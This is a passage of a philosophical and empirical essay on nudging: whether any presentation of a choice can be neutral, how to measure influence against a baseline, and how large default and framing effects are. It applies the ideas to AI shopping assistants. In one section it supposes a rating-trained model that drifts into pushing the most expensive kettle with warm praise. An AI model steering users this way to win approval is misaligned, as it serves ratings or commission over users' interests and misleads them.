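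Choosing which questions to ask also shapes a person's choice, however. An assistant cannot ask someone everything about a job offer, and it could start with salary or with living far from her parents. Koralus admits that merely asking questions does not guarantee autonomy, and that a tutor's own view "will certainly guide" which questions the student explores. A person can reason carefully and still reach the conclusion someone else wanted. *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (Parmer, 2023) describes this as a distinct form of manipulation, in which designers rely on people to guide themselves towards the designers' ends.

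Koralus's main safeguard is that the system must aim to help users reach a stable judgment. He would also give users control over their systems and let them choose which communities' questions to draw on. An outsider may find it hard to check what a system aims at, but can test whether the user's judgment is stable. The assistant could ask about the parents first and the salary second, or a rival assistant could ask its own questions. The user could then see whether she still wanted the job. Like separating the people who choose option A in either order from those who choose whichever comes first, this test needs no influence-free baseline. Somebody still has to decide which questions are appropriate, and Koralus concedes that nobody can ever settle that completely.

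### Carolyn, Bill and James

Ivanković and Moles defend a version of the inevitability argument against the claim that design makes influence worse. In their version of the example, Carolyn manages a single cafeteria and can predict the effects of every layout available to her, including leaving the food where it is. A customer recognises her layout from a magazine article and accuses her of manipulating him. Carolyn replies that she has a fairly good idea of what any layout would do, so even if she had picked a different one, she would still have been knowingly choosing what her customers would tend to eat.

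Naïve Bill, by contrast, has spent a week at "Heuristics School" and knows the effect of just one layout. When he starts managing a cafeteria, he tries it out. Ivanković and Moles think the customer has a legitimate complaint against Bill, because Bill could have avoided using what he had learned. With any other layout, he would not have known which way he was steering people.

Bill and Carolyn have equal control over where the food goes. Controlling how its position affects people also requires knowledge. Bill has this second kind of control only if he uses his one trick, but Carolyn has it whatever she does. Ivanković and Moles conclude that she can't be at fault merely for having it, though she is still responsible for which layout she chose.

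The story of James extends this to doing nothing. The customer organises a protest and Carolyn loses her job. The remaining staff, who know nothing about behaviour, accidentally recreate almost the same layout. Then James arrives, knowing as much as Carolyn did, sees what the layout will do, and happily leaves it alone. Ivanković and Moles find no moral difference between his passivity and her activity, and they think the customer has equal reason to complain about either. If they are right, a layout can't be defended on the grounds that nobody designed it, at least once the person in charge knows its effects and could change it.

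Carolyn needs only modest knowledge. She may make occasional mistakes, and she need not be able to put her predictions into numbers or predict what any particular customer will eat. A casino's designers know that most gamblers will leave with less money than they brought, without knowing who will pull which lever. A prison warden who has only red and green paint, and good evidence that green calms the inmates, is in Carolyn's position without being an expert on behaviour.

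A critic might answer that Carolyn intended the effect, while James may only have foreseen it. Ivanković and Moles think this matters much less when the effect is nearly certain. They cite experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe in which people often treated foreseen harmful side effects as intentional. But they acknowledge that people usually did not treat foreseen benefits this way, and benefits are what nudgers say they are producing. The experiments also show only how people judge such cases, and people might be wrong. They give some support for blaming James if he leaves a harmful layout in place, but much less for the claim that deliberately steering people towards salad is no different from leaving in place a layout that happens to do so.

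Treating Carolyn and James alike also doesn't establish that both are innocent. One could just as well conclude that the customer has a complaint against both. Ivanković and Moles reject this because Carolyn can't avoid controlling the outcome. Her employer, however, could have avoided it by hiring someone who knew less. They concede that employers can sometimes do without a knowing designer, either by keeping experts out of the job or by randomising the layout. But they think this would usually be a mistake, because ignorant managers can do harm and will be harder to find as knowledge about behaviour spreads.

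The story of James does not refute Grüne-Yanoff's objection either. A republican can agree that James is no better than Carolyn and say that the customers are subject to alien control under both, because power that the customers do not control makes them unfree whether or not the manager uses it. Giving the customers some say over how the manager runs the cafeteria would help them, much as Schmidt recommends for governments.

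Ivanković and Moles's conclusion leaves open whether Carolyn should favour health, profit or something else. Suppose she knows that one layout sells more vegetables and another sells more of the expensive cake. Customers may complain if she chooses the cake, but they have no separate complaint that she thought about the effects. Ivanković and Moles also deny that a designed layout must influence customers more than an unplanned one. Some customers may want a balanced diet but be unable to resist the desserts that a previous manager happened to put in front. For them, Carolyn's redesign may replace a stronger influence with a weaker one. An unplanned setting is therefore a poor baseline if the aim is to start with little influence.

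### Developers who test each version

Ivanković and Moles do not discuss companies that test different versions of an AI system on users, so applying their argument to these companies is an inference. Their only remark about AI is a footnote saying that it might eliminate the role of choice architects "in the distant future". For now, developers decide what to build and release, and a developer that measures the effects of each version has the kind of knowledge that Carolyn has.

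Suppose a company tests three orders for its shopping assistant's list of kettles, including the current one, on three random groups of users. With the first order, 12% of users buy the most expensive kettle, compared with 18% with the second and 25% with the third. If these are the only orders available, the company now knows roughly what will happen whichever one it releases. It can therefore control the outcome, even though it can't tell from these figures how much influence each order has. If Ivanković and Moles are right, the company can't excuse the current order by saying that nobody designed it to sell expensive kettles. Users can object if the company chose the third order to earn more commission, but not merely because it looked at the sales figures.

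A real assistant can word an answer in countless ways, and its developer may have tested only a few. Ivanković and Moles describe a similar case, in which Bridget can predict the effects of various techniques but knows nothing about her other options. They say that control is not inevitable for her, because she could choose an option whose effects she can't predict. Most developers probably resemble Bridget more than Carolyn, at least when it comes to wording answers. So a company that tests three wordings and releases the one that sells most can't claim that steering was unavoidable.

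It would be strange, though, to tell the company to release an untested wording just to avoid influencing users deliberately, especially if the answer is about medicine. Ivanković and Moles recognize this problem and suggest that the more good Bridget could do with what she knows, the less it matters that she avoid controlling people. On this view, what a developer does with its knowledge soon matters more than whether it could have stayed ignorant.

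A developer may also know one effect of a version and not others. The company in the example measured purchases, so it knows how the third order affected sales, as Carolyn knows the effects of her arrangements. But it may not know, any more than an untrained manager would, whether that order left people regretting what they bought or trusting the assistant less.

In another respect, an assistant's developer could go further than Carolyn, who predicts only what her customers will do as a group. Ivanković and Moles say that to predict what the angry customer would eat, she would have to know his tastes and values intimately. An assistant with months of a user's conversations may come closer to knowing him that well. Steering one person using what he has confided is closer to what Hausman and Welch feared than moving the salad is.

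### Effects that nobody predicted

Developers often train a model on users' ratings of its answers, so it gives more of the kinds of answers that users rated highly. Suppose a model trained this way starts to list the most expensive kettle first and praise it warmly, because users like confident recommendations. Nobody at the company planned or foresaw this.

The model's wording became common because users responded well to it, whereas the staff who recreated Carolyn's layout by accident did not place the food based on how customers would respond. The developer therefore differs from the staff, even though it at first looks more like them than like Carolyn or Bill. The wording is a little like Koralus's old cities, which also took shape without a plan through a long series of adjustments, except that here a company chose what the adjustments would favour.

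The developer resembles Bill in one way: it knew that training on ratings would produce answers that users rate more highly, and it could have chosen not to train the model that way. But it did not know how the training would affect which kettle people bought, so in Ivanković and Moles's sense it did not control that choice. Hausman and Welch would also have trouble saying whose will the model imposed on the shoppers, because the developer wanted satisfied users and had no view about kettles. Hausman and Welch's objection would apply directly if the model had a will of its own, but that claim is much more contested.

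The developer remains ignorant only until someone looks at the sales data. If the developer learns how the model affects kettle sales and leaves it unchanged, the developer is in James's position. That could give a company a reason not to look. Ivanković and Moles's definition partly addresses this problem because it covers designers who "can reliably predict" the outcomes, which arguably includes a company that could find out with a week of testing. They also cite with approval the view that designers are accountable for predictable harms they did not intend. Their example is a cafeteria manager who gives the best spot to iron-enriched food, which is good for most customers but dangerous for those with a rare condition that makes iron build up in the body. A developer with the data and staff to check for such effects has a weak excuse for not knowing about them.

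## The case for measuring from the least influential option

A developer that has tested several versions of an assistant knows how much their influence on users differs, but not how far any version is from having no influence. It could give up on the second question and measure every version against the one that influences users least. Surveyors, similarly, can only measure a hill's height relative to something else, and mean sea level works well enough because everyone uses it.

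The proposal also gives critics of nudging a reply to the inevitability argument, which holds that an objection that applies to every arrangement gives no reason to prefer one over another. Under the proposal, a designer would have to justify only the steering that could have been avoided. Every operation carries some risk, but a surgeon can't use that fact to excuse a risk she could have avoided. Similarly, a company could say that any list of kettles would have steered its users somewhat, and a regulator could answer that this list steered them more than it had to.

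Several writers come close to this idea, though none states it as a rule. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that developers should approximate a neutrality they cannot achieve. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote in a 1986 book that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". But according to Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, Raz argued in the same book that a state can neither achieve nor even approximate neutrality between rival ideas of the good life. Raz was also writing about even-handedness, and an even-handed answer may still influence people a good deal. Ivanković and Moles mention in passing that a designer might favour the arrangement that imposes the smallest burdens, or a more "natural" ordering, but they don't choose between these standards.

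On one possible reconstruction of the rule, someone lists the available arrangements and picks a measure of how much each one moves people's choices. The arrangement with the lowest score becomes the baseline. The influence of any other arrangement is then the difference between what people choose under it and what they choose under the baseline.

A researcher can work out the scores without already having a zero by comparing the arrangements with one another. In the earlier example of two orders, 70% of users chose option A when it came first and 40% did when B came first, and that 30-point gap is the same whatever the baseline. The best reason for treating an arrangement as the zero is that its results are close to those of all the others, so it makes little difference whichever of them people would have met instead.

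If Koralus is right that equivalent descriptions often lead to roughly the same results, then for many choices it will hardly matter which arrangement is least influential. The rule is harder to apply where the results differ.

### Required choice, random order and symmetrical wording

Required choice is the obvious candidate for the least influential option, because without a default nobody can end up with an option through inertia. In *Which Way To Nudge?*, Goldin (2015) gives it as a possible example of a "revelatory frame", an arrangement in which people choose what they really prefer. He thinks such an arrangement is usually the best policy if it exists and can be used without added burden or expense. People who would choose the same thing under any arrangement lose nothing, and everyone else gets what they want.

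In practice, a default often remains even when people are required to choose. Goldin describes an employer that required its staff to decide whether to join a savings plan. Anyone who ignored the requirement stayed out of the plan, so staying out was still the default. Most firms would not sack someone for failing to choose, and even an employee who was sacked would be out of the plan.

Even if everyone answers, some option will feel more like carrying on as before. Goldin notes that a new employee who has never had a savings plan may see joining as a change, while a colleague who had one in her last job may see it as a continuation. Removing the printed default may leave this pull in place and make it harder to detect, since a printed default at least shows an observer which way the pull goes. Koralus separately objects that a required choice is slightly coercive, because employees must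 deal with the form before they can get on with what they wanted to do.

The case for random order is that nobody steers people's choices. Ivanković and Moles quote the political theorist Martin Wilkinson, who says that in a randomised setting no person is "under anyone else's control". This fits his wider view, which he summarised for a London School of Economics blog, that whether a nudge manipulates people depends on what the nudger intends. Officials who require a cooling-off period for hire purchase may not care whether customers send the goods back, in which case they aren't trying to control anyone. Officials who say they will regulate if nudging fails plainly want a particular result. Someone who orders a list by tossing a coin has no particular result in mind, and so isn't trying to control anyone either.

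Grill (2014), in *Expanding the Nudge*, accepts that randomising avoids intentional nudging but says it "seems silly". He suggests that designers could avoid it more sensibly by deciding on other grounds, such as cost and beauty. A Zen garden in a park may inspire meditation, and open lawns may inspire sport, but a council that wanted the most beautiful park for its money has not tried to produce either. Grill doesn't think this makes the result morally neutral. He argues that anyone who can change an artificial setting without effort or expense needs as good a reason for leaving it alone as for changing it. That counts against exempting any arrangement from justification by default, but not against using one as a zero point for measurement, as sea level is used for altitude.

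Ivanković and Moles doubt that randomising is possible in many settings. They find it hard to imagine a randomised park or cafeteria, or a doctor who draws lots to decide how to describe a treatment. This objection has less force for an AI assistant, because software can easily shuffle a list. Their other objection still applies. If the order is truly random, some customers will see a harmful option in the best place, and a designer who removes the harmful arrangements is designing again. She would then find it hard to justify keeping arrangements that benefit nobody.

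A more basic problem with using random order for measurement is that it doesn't reduce the number of people affected by order. In the example of options A and B, tossing a coin for each user gave an average of 55%, but the 30 in every 100 who choose whatever comes first still do so. Half of them now go to A and half to B, so the effects cancel out in the total.

The total can also mislead. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, point out that if the wording of a referendum question affects how people vote, randomising between two wordings pulls the result towards 50%. Suppose that 49% of voters would say yes to either wording, 21% would say no to either, and 30% would vote whichever way their wording favours. If each wording appears on half the ballots, the yes vote is 49 + 15 = 64%. A proposal that needs a two-thirds majority would fail, although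 70% of the voters unaffected by the wording support it. Goldin and Reck suggest that in such cases it may be best to isolate the votes of this unaffected group.

Symmetrical wording is meant to treat each side equally within a single presentation. A doctor can say that after five years 90 patients in 100 are alive and 10 are dead, but she still has to say one figure first, just as a pension form has to list either joining or declining first. Some choices may have no symmetrical version. Goldin gives the example of an incentive that a policymaker can present only as a gain or as a loss. Which one the policymaker picks can affect behavior. Goldin cites research by Tatiana Homonoff in which a small tax on disposable bags reduced their use more than an equal bonus for shoppers who did without them.

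### A zero that moves

All of these candidates have some influence, but the rule requires only that one have less than the rest. To test this, suppose the assistant in the example of A and B can use a required choice as well as the two lists. Users must type the name of the option they want, and 50% of them choose A.

One possible measure of an arrangement's influence is its largest gap from any of the others. This is 30 points, from 70 to 40, for both the list with A first and the list with B first. It is only 20 for the required choice, which therefore becomes the zero point. Relative to that point, listing A first moves 20 users in every 100 towards A, and listing B first moves 10 towards B. A regulator would like to have figures of this kind.

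Now suppose someone describes a fourth arrangement, in which the assistant preselects A and users who want B have to undo that choice. Under this arrangement, 90% of users end up with A. The company does not intend to use it.

| Arrangement | Users choosing A | Largest gap, first three arrangements | Largest gap, all four | Average gap, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A listed first | 70% | 30 | 30 | 23.3 |
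| B listed first | 40% | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Required choice | 50% | 20 | 40 | 23.3 |
| A preselected | 90% | – | 50 | 36.7 |

Listing A first is now the arrangement whose largest gap from any other is smallest, so it becomes the zero. If the company has been listing A first all along, its measured influence falls from 20 points to zero, although its users see exactly what they saw before. This happens because the zero is always the arrangement nearest the midpoint between the two extremes, and the midpoint has moved from 55 to 65. A company could therefore look moderate by describing an extreme design that it promises never to use.

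Using the average gap reduces the effect of a single extreme design, but here it ties listing A first with the required choice. Adding a second version of the preselected page, in a different colour but with the same 90% result, would break the tie in favour of listing A first. So this measure depends on how many near-copies of an arrangement are counted.

A natural repair is to pair every arrangement favouring A with a mirror image favouring B. If the assistant preselects B and 20% of users still end up with A, the midpoint returns to 55 and the required choice becomes the zero again under either measure. This works for lists and ticked boxes, but the mirror image of a warm recommendation is less clear, because it could be equal warmth about B or coldness about A. Deciding between these takes a judgment about what treats A and B evenly, so finding the least influential arrangement depends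 on that judgment.

Random order causes a different problem. If we add it to the original three arrangements, its 55% gives it a largest gap of only 15 points, smaller than that of the required choice. Yet the order decides the choice of 30 users in every 100, just as it does when the company always lists A first. The measure compares totals, in which changes in opposite directions cancel out. A better measure would count the individuals whose choices change, but a researcher would have to watch the same people choose under several arrangements, which Goldin warns can itself change the results. For example, someone who has already thought hard about two options may pay less attention to the default the next time she sees them.

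A regulator could still settle the matter by publishing a list of permitted arrangements and a measure before any company reports its figures. That would make companies comparable and prevent the trick with the preselected page. But the resulting number would measure only how far a company had departed from the official baseline, not how far users had moved from an uninfluenced state.

### Choices and attention

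All of these measures count choices, but an arrangement can take up a lot of attention while barely changing what people choose. Goldin observes that many computer programs have hundreds of minor settings and that few users would want to decide on each one. If a program made a user choose all 200 of its settings and she took five seconds over each, she would spend nearly 17 minutes on them. If she ended up with almost exactly the settings the manufacturer would have given her, the questions would have had hardly any influence on her choices, but far more influence than the defaults on how she spent her time.

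The two measures therefore give different zero points. Counting choices may favour a required choice, while counting minutes will usually favour a default. The demand on attention also varies from person to person. Goldin cites Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir's argument that attention is especially scarce for people under financial pressure, who may therefore find it harder to resist a nudge.

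Saving attention can also be a good reason to follow the arrangement. Goldin notes that people may pick an early item on a list partly because they are biased towards whatever they consider first and partly because they would rather not read the rest. A shopper who takes the first decent kettle to save ten minutes has responded to the order, but she hasn't necessarily made a mistake. If we count only choices, we can't tell her from a shopper who would have preferred the third kettle but never noticed it.

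Some philosophers grade influence by how manipulative it is rather than by how much it changes people's choices. Dowding and Oprea, in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" for the degree of manipulation, alongside conditions about honesty and suitable reasons. Such a standard would not depend on which unused designs are included in the comparison. But it would not measure how much an arrangement affects choices, and an honest arrangement can have a large effect.

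### Looking for preferences instead

Behavioural welfare economists use the same data to ask what people prefer, and they don't need to call any arrangement neutral. B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009 that analysts rely on the choices a person makes consistently across arrangements. Where her choices conflict, an analyst may add a "refinement", judging that one arrangement reveals her preferences more reliably and discarding what she chose under the other. Goldin and Reck argue that researchers usually observe each person under only one arrangement, so they can't tell who is consistent. They add that, without a refinement, researchers learn nothing about what people who follow the arrangement prefer, though these are the people whose choices a designer affects.

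Goldin and Reck found a way to learn about the consistent people as a group without identifying any of them. Suppose that order only ever pulls users towards the first item. Then anyone who picks A from a list headed by B would certainly have picked it from a list headed by A, which is why the figures imply that 40% of users always choose A, 30% always choose B and 30% follow the order. Among the consistent users, the share who prefer A is

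40 / (40 + 30) ≈ 57%

The users who follow the order may have preferences too, but their choices don't reveal them. The share of all users who prefer A could be anywhere from 40%, if all of these users prefer B, to 70%, if they all prefer A. Assuming people would choose what they prefer if order had no influence on them, the missing number *b*, the percentage who would then choose A, is in the same range. This doesn't settle the exact value of *b*, since both the 50% from the required choice and the 55% from random order are in the range.

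The interpretation of the 57% depends on one's view of the people who follow the order. Goldin and Reck allow for the position that these people have no preference that ought to count, in which case the 57% is the final answer. Anyone who thinks these users do want something still has to account for 30% of the population.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculation relies on four assumptions. The easiest to satisfy is that the company decides at random who sees which list. If it shows one list to weekend shoppers and the other to weekday shoppers, the gap may reflect different tastes rather than order.

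The order must also be irrelevant to what users want. Goldin gives the example of Bob, who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. If Bob enjoys each more in its season, the season has changed his preference and there is no framing effect to remove. An observer can't tell whether this is so from Bob's choices alone and has to judge what matters to him. Similarly, if the assistant always delivers the first item sooner, a user who picks whichever kettle is listed first may want faster delivery.

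The method assumes that people who choose the same option under every arrangement tested want that option. This assumption fails if a second bias affects their choices under all of those arrangements. Goldin and Reck imagine people choosing between a smaller sum now and a larger one later, with one of the two as the default. Some take the smaller sum whatever the default, because they are impatient in a way they would not endorse on reflection. The method counts them as preferring the smaller sum. To detect the mistake, a researcher would also have to vary the payment dates.

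The remaining assumption is that nobody avoids an item because it comes first. Some users may do so because they suspect an advertisement. Goldin and Reck call such people "frame-defiers". Suppose they make up 10% of users in the example. The 40% who choose A when B comes first then consist of 30% who always choose A and 10% who are avoiding B. The 30% who choose B when A comes first consist of 20% who always choose B and the same 10%, who are now avoiding A. The share of consistent users who prefer A is therefore 30 out of 50, or 60%, and the method's answer of 57% is too close to an even split. Goldin and Reck prove that the error always goes in that direction.

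Defiers weaken the estimate for the whole population much more. If there could be any number of them, the figures of 70% and 40% are consistent with anywhere from 10% to 100% of users preferring A. Goldin and Reck also show that a majority can choose one option under both arrangements although most people prefer the other. Suppose that 80% choose A when it comes first and 60% choose A when B comes first. This could happen if 40% always choose A, 40% choose whichever option comes first and 20% are defiers, who choose whichever comes second. If everyone whose choice depends on the order prefers B, then 60% of users prefer B, although most chose A both times.

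### What the order-followers want

Goldin argues that a designer who wants as many people as possible to get what they prefer should consider only the people whose choice depends on the arrangement. Everyone else ends up with the same option either way, apart from any effort involved. He estimates what the affected people want by combining the two lists with a third arrangement that he is willing to treat as revealing people's preferences.

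In the running example, suppose that the required choice reveals what people really want. Then 50% of all users prefer A. Since 40% always choose A, only 10 of the 30 in every 100 who follow the order can prefer it. As a formula, the share of order-followers who prefer A is

(50 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 1/3

The other two-thirds prefer B, so the company should list B first. Sunstein and Thaler's test, which picks the default that the fewest people reject, would put A first, because 30% of users reject A when it is listed first and 40% reject B when B is listed first.

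The result depends heavily on whether the third arrangement, the required choice, really reveals what users prefer. If 60% of users prefer A and the required choice is off by ten points, then two-thirds of the order-followers prefer A, and the company should list A first. The required choice therefore has to meet a higher standard here than it would as a zero point set by convention, because the company is using it as evidence of what people want, and that evidence can be wrong.

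Without such an arrangement, a researcher might assume that the order-followers want the same things as everyone else. Goldin gives reasons to doubt this. Experienced buyers of car insurance are probably less sensitive to the default than first-time buyers, and they may also be older and feel differently about risk. How much people care can also matter. If users who prefer A feel strongly and those who prefer B hardly mind, those who prefer B will be more likely to take whatever comes first, and the 57% will overstate how many users prefer A.

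Goldin and Reck suggest correcting for differences that the researcher can see. Suppose half the users are regulars and half are newcomers. Among regulars, 50% choose A when it comes first and 40% choose it when B comes first. Among newcomers, the figures are 90% and 40%. The overall results are still 70% and 40%, but only 44% of consistent regulars prefer A, compared with 80% of consistent newcomers. If the order-followers in each half resemble the consistent users in the same half, an estimated 62% of all users prefer A. The correction helps only if the researcher has recorded the differences that matter.

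Another method is to change how easily the arrangement sways people without changing what they want, for instance by asking some of them to memorise a ten-digit number before they choose. Comparing their choices with those of people who have nothing to memorise gives information about the people who follow the arrangement only because of the extra burden. The researcher then has to extend the result to everyone else.

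Goldin and Reck tested their approach on workplace pension data. A sizable majority of the consistent employees preferred to enrol. Employees who were more sensitive to the default tended to favour enrolling more, so assuming that the two groups had the same preferences would have been a mistake. Employees likely to leave the firm within two years were disproportionately against enrolling.

How much anyone can learn this way depends on the underlying theory of decision-making. In *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, Benkert and Netzer (2018) work out which kinds of theory allow a nudger to get the necessary information from people's choices. Netzer told the University of Zurich that nobody can say conclusively whether nudging makes sense until economics, psychology and neuroscience make it possible to assess it consistently.

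Knowing every user's preference would still not be enough to measure influence. Suppose exactly half the users prefer A, as the required choice suggested. Listing A first leaves 20 users in every 100 with an option they did not want, and listing B first leaves 10, so listing B first is better for users. But the order decides the outcome for the same 30 users in both cases, including those who get the option they prefer.

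## How strongly defaults, order and wording move people

In the example of options A and B, the order of the list determines what 30 in 100 users choose. Researchers have measured many real effects of this kind. Some defaults shift more than 30 in 100 people, while the average nudge in a large set of government trials shifted fewer than two. The size of these effects determines how much the inevitability argument matters in practice.

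### What the argument needs to be true

The slogan that no presentation is neutral could mean that, for a given choice, at least two available arrangements lead to different results. It could also mean that any two arrangements lead to different results, or even that every arrangement changes what every person chooses.

The claim that arrangement changes every person's choice is false in the example, where 70% of users choose the same option in either order. Thaler and Sunstein never made that claim, since they exempted people with settled tastes. The claim that any two arrangements lead to different choices is also hard to believe, because it would cover two pension forms printed in slightly different shades of grey.

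The argument holds if even two arrangements lead users to different choices. If users choose differently depending on whether A or B comes first, the result of any third arrangement must differ from at least one of those two results. So whatever arrangement a designer picks, some other one would have led to different choices.

The fact that two arrangements lead to different choices may not matter much. Suppose a hospital can describe an operation in ten ways. With any of the first nine, 50% of patients agree to the operation, but with the tenth, which dwells on the scalpel, only 30% agree. The inevitability argument still applies, but the hospital can choose freely among the nine, and 50% is an obvious baseline for judging the tenth. The argument is a bigger problem when the arrangements a designer would seriously consider give widely different results.

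### Defaults

Defaults have some of the largest effects. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 sets of results covering nearly 74,000 people. Each compared opt-out, where an option applies unless people decline it, with opt-in, where they have to ask for it. On average, the opt-out and opt-in groups differed by 0.68 standard deviations (*d* = 0.68), where the standard deviation measures how much individuals vary. In the 38 sets that recorded a choice between two options, opt-out raised uptake by an average of 27 percentage points.

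Opt-out defaults significantly raised uptake in 46 of the 58 cases, made no significant difference in ten and significantly lowered it in two. Defaults worked better in consumer decisions than in environmental ones, and better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. Jachimowicz and colleagues left out comparisons with a required choice, so we can't tell from their 27-point difference, or from the gap between the two lists, how much influence each default has.

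An experiment in Afghanistan found an even larger gap. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees to different versions of a savings account linked to their salaries. Enrolling people by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as a 50 percent matching contribution did. The researchers attributed the effect mainly to a bias towards the present and the mental effort of thinking through different ways to save.

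A default can have a large effect on pension enrolment but a much smaller effect on savings. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine plans, taking into account that American employees often change jobs and withdraw much of their pension money when they do. They found that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only 0.6% of income. Raising contributions automatically each year added only another 0.3%, partly because just 40% of the employees with this default accepted the first increase. The earlier estimate for automatic enrolment was 2.2%, according to InvestmentNews' *401(k) auto features don't help savings as much as thought, researchers find*.

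The effect of a default can also shrink over time. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) used data from more than 100 American plans and a representative British survey. Automatic enrolment had clearly raised saving after 12 months, but the average gain was modest by 36 months. An auditor measuring how strongly a default influences people therefore has to specify an outcome and a date as well as a baseline.

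Organ donation is the most famous case. In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein reported that registration rates were nearly 60 percentage points higher in European countries that presume consent than in those that require people to sign up. But registration does not guarantee a donation, and in many countries the family can still refuse. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compared six countries that switched to presumed consent with 18 that did not. The estimated effect of switching was an average of 1.21 more deceased donors per million people a year (95% confidence interval −0.70 to 3.12), so the data are compatible with a small fall or a useful rise.

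That average combines a gain of 4.92 per million in Wales with a loss of 3.25 in England. The number of living donors, whom the law did not target, fell by 4.59 per million, or 29%. In further surveys and experiments, Güntürkün and colleagues found that people were less willing to donate while alive under presumed consent, partly because they thought the policy had already secured enough organs. The national figures are somewhat uncertain because England, Scotland and the Netherlands all switched during the Covid pandemic, which may have disrupted transplants more in some countries than in others. Still, researchers who counted only deceased donors could have concluded that the default did little.

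### The dispute over publication bias

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 450 results on defaults, labels, reminders, social comparisons and other techniques. They found an average effect of *d* = 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. If half of people would otherwise choose the favoured option, an effect of 0.43 would raise that share to about 71%.

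However, small studies tended to report larger effects, as one would expect if researchers and journals mostly publish nudges that worked. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that averages several statistical models of this bias. The table gives their results for all nudges combined and for three types. The last column shows how many times more probable the data are if the average effect is zero than if it is not.

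| Type of nudge | Average *d* before correction | After correction | Support for a zero average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Information, such as labels and rewording | 0.25 | 0.00 | 33.84 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 1.12 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 9.05 |

There is strong evidence that the average effect of information nudges is about zero. For structure nudges, the evidence is almost evenly balanced between an effect and no effect. The paper's title is accurate for the combined sample, but finding no evidence of an effect is different from finding evidence that there is none. The combined result also depends on how the data are analysed. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average rose to 0.11 and the data favoured an effect by about three to one.

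Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08, but they named defaults as an exception to their scepticism. Jachimowicz and colleagues had checked the default studies for publication bias and found that, if anything, large effects were missing. Adding eight hypothetical studies to fill the gap raised their average from 0.68 to 0.80, though they warned that one of their checks is unreliable when results vary so much.

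Another way to deal with publication bias is to use a complete set of trials. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) draws on the records of two American "nudge units", teams that use behavioural science to improve government services. It covers 126 randomised trials with more than 23 million people in total, and most of the trials had never appeared in a paper. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, from 17.2%. The average in 26 academic papers was 8.7 points.

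The academic studies were much smaller, with a median of 484 people per nudged group, compared with 10,006 in the government trials. A typical academic study could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more, so many of those with statistically significant results must have tested a strong nudge or been lucky. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that researchers write up and publish trials without significant results only about a tenth as often as trials with them. The published version of their paper, *RCTs to scale*, attributes about 70 percent of the gap between the two averages to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. For example, the academic studies used more in-person contact, while the government mostly sent letters and emails.

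The 1.4-point figure is almost no evidence about defaults, because the nudge units could rarely change one and the analysis left out the single trial in which they did.

Newer and larger reviews have not settled the dispute. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) describes a review by Hu and colleagues that combined 14 earlier meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies. The average effect size was 0.27. It was 0.29 after one correction for publication bias and 0.004 after another, which may overcorrect. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) drew on 269 meta-analyses of nudges, financial incentives and training in decision-making. Its average effect size fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction, with a lot of unexplained variation between the effects.

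### What an average near zero can hide

These averages matter to policymakers, because a nudge that backfires has failed. But it has still influenced people, so the variation between effects is more relevant to the inevitability argument than their average. If half of all nudges moved people strongly in the intended direction and the other half moved them equally strongly the other way, the average effect would be zero, but the arrangement would matter every time. Mertens and colleagues estimated that about 15% of nudges would backfire, and Maier and colleagues found that effects varied in every area they examined except finance.

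Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) makes a similar point with fruit. If apples keep people healthy and oranges make them ill, the average effect of fruit may be zero even though both fruits affect health. The article also criticises Maier and Szaszi for emphasising the average when their own models imply wide variation. Depending on the model, the nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44.

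These two figures are weaker evidence for nudging than they look. The models assume that true effects follow a bell curve, and the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero averages about 0.8 standard deviations. So the figures mostly reflect how widely the models spread the effects. Szaszi and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent variation may come from uneven publication bias. Replication Index also tried a method that does not assume a bell curve, which gave an average of 0.37 for positive results, with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.60. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but it is hard to believe that all the positive findings were flukes.

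Effects can also cancel out within a single trial. Suppose an assistant labels option A "most popular", and of every 100 users, 15 switch from B to A to follow the crowd and 15 switch from A to B to avoid it. A trial that compares only totals would show no effect, even though the label changed 30 choices. There is some evidence that a nudge's effect depends on the person. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports research in which people's susceptibility depended on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether they were thinking carefully or knew about the nudge. This counts against Mitchell's hope that people can escape such influences by reflecting.

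### Koralus's equivalent wordings

Koralus warns that a superficial reading of popular books can make framing effects seem to be everywhere. If he is right that many choices can be described in a large number of equivalent ways with roughly the same average results, framing effects are not inevitable for those choices.

Part of his evidence concerns the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, as the law students did with their extra holiday. Koralus cites a 2003 paper by the economist John List and later brain research as evidence that the effect weakens as people gain experience of trading. This suggests that someone who often shops online may respond less to how an assistant presents a kettle, but it is less reassuring about a patient who will decide on an operation only once and so can't build up that experience.

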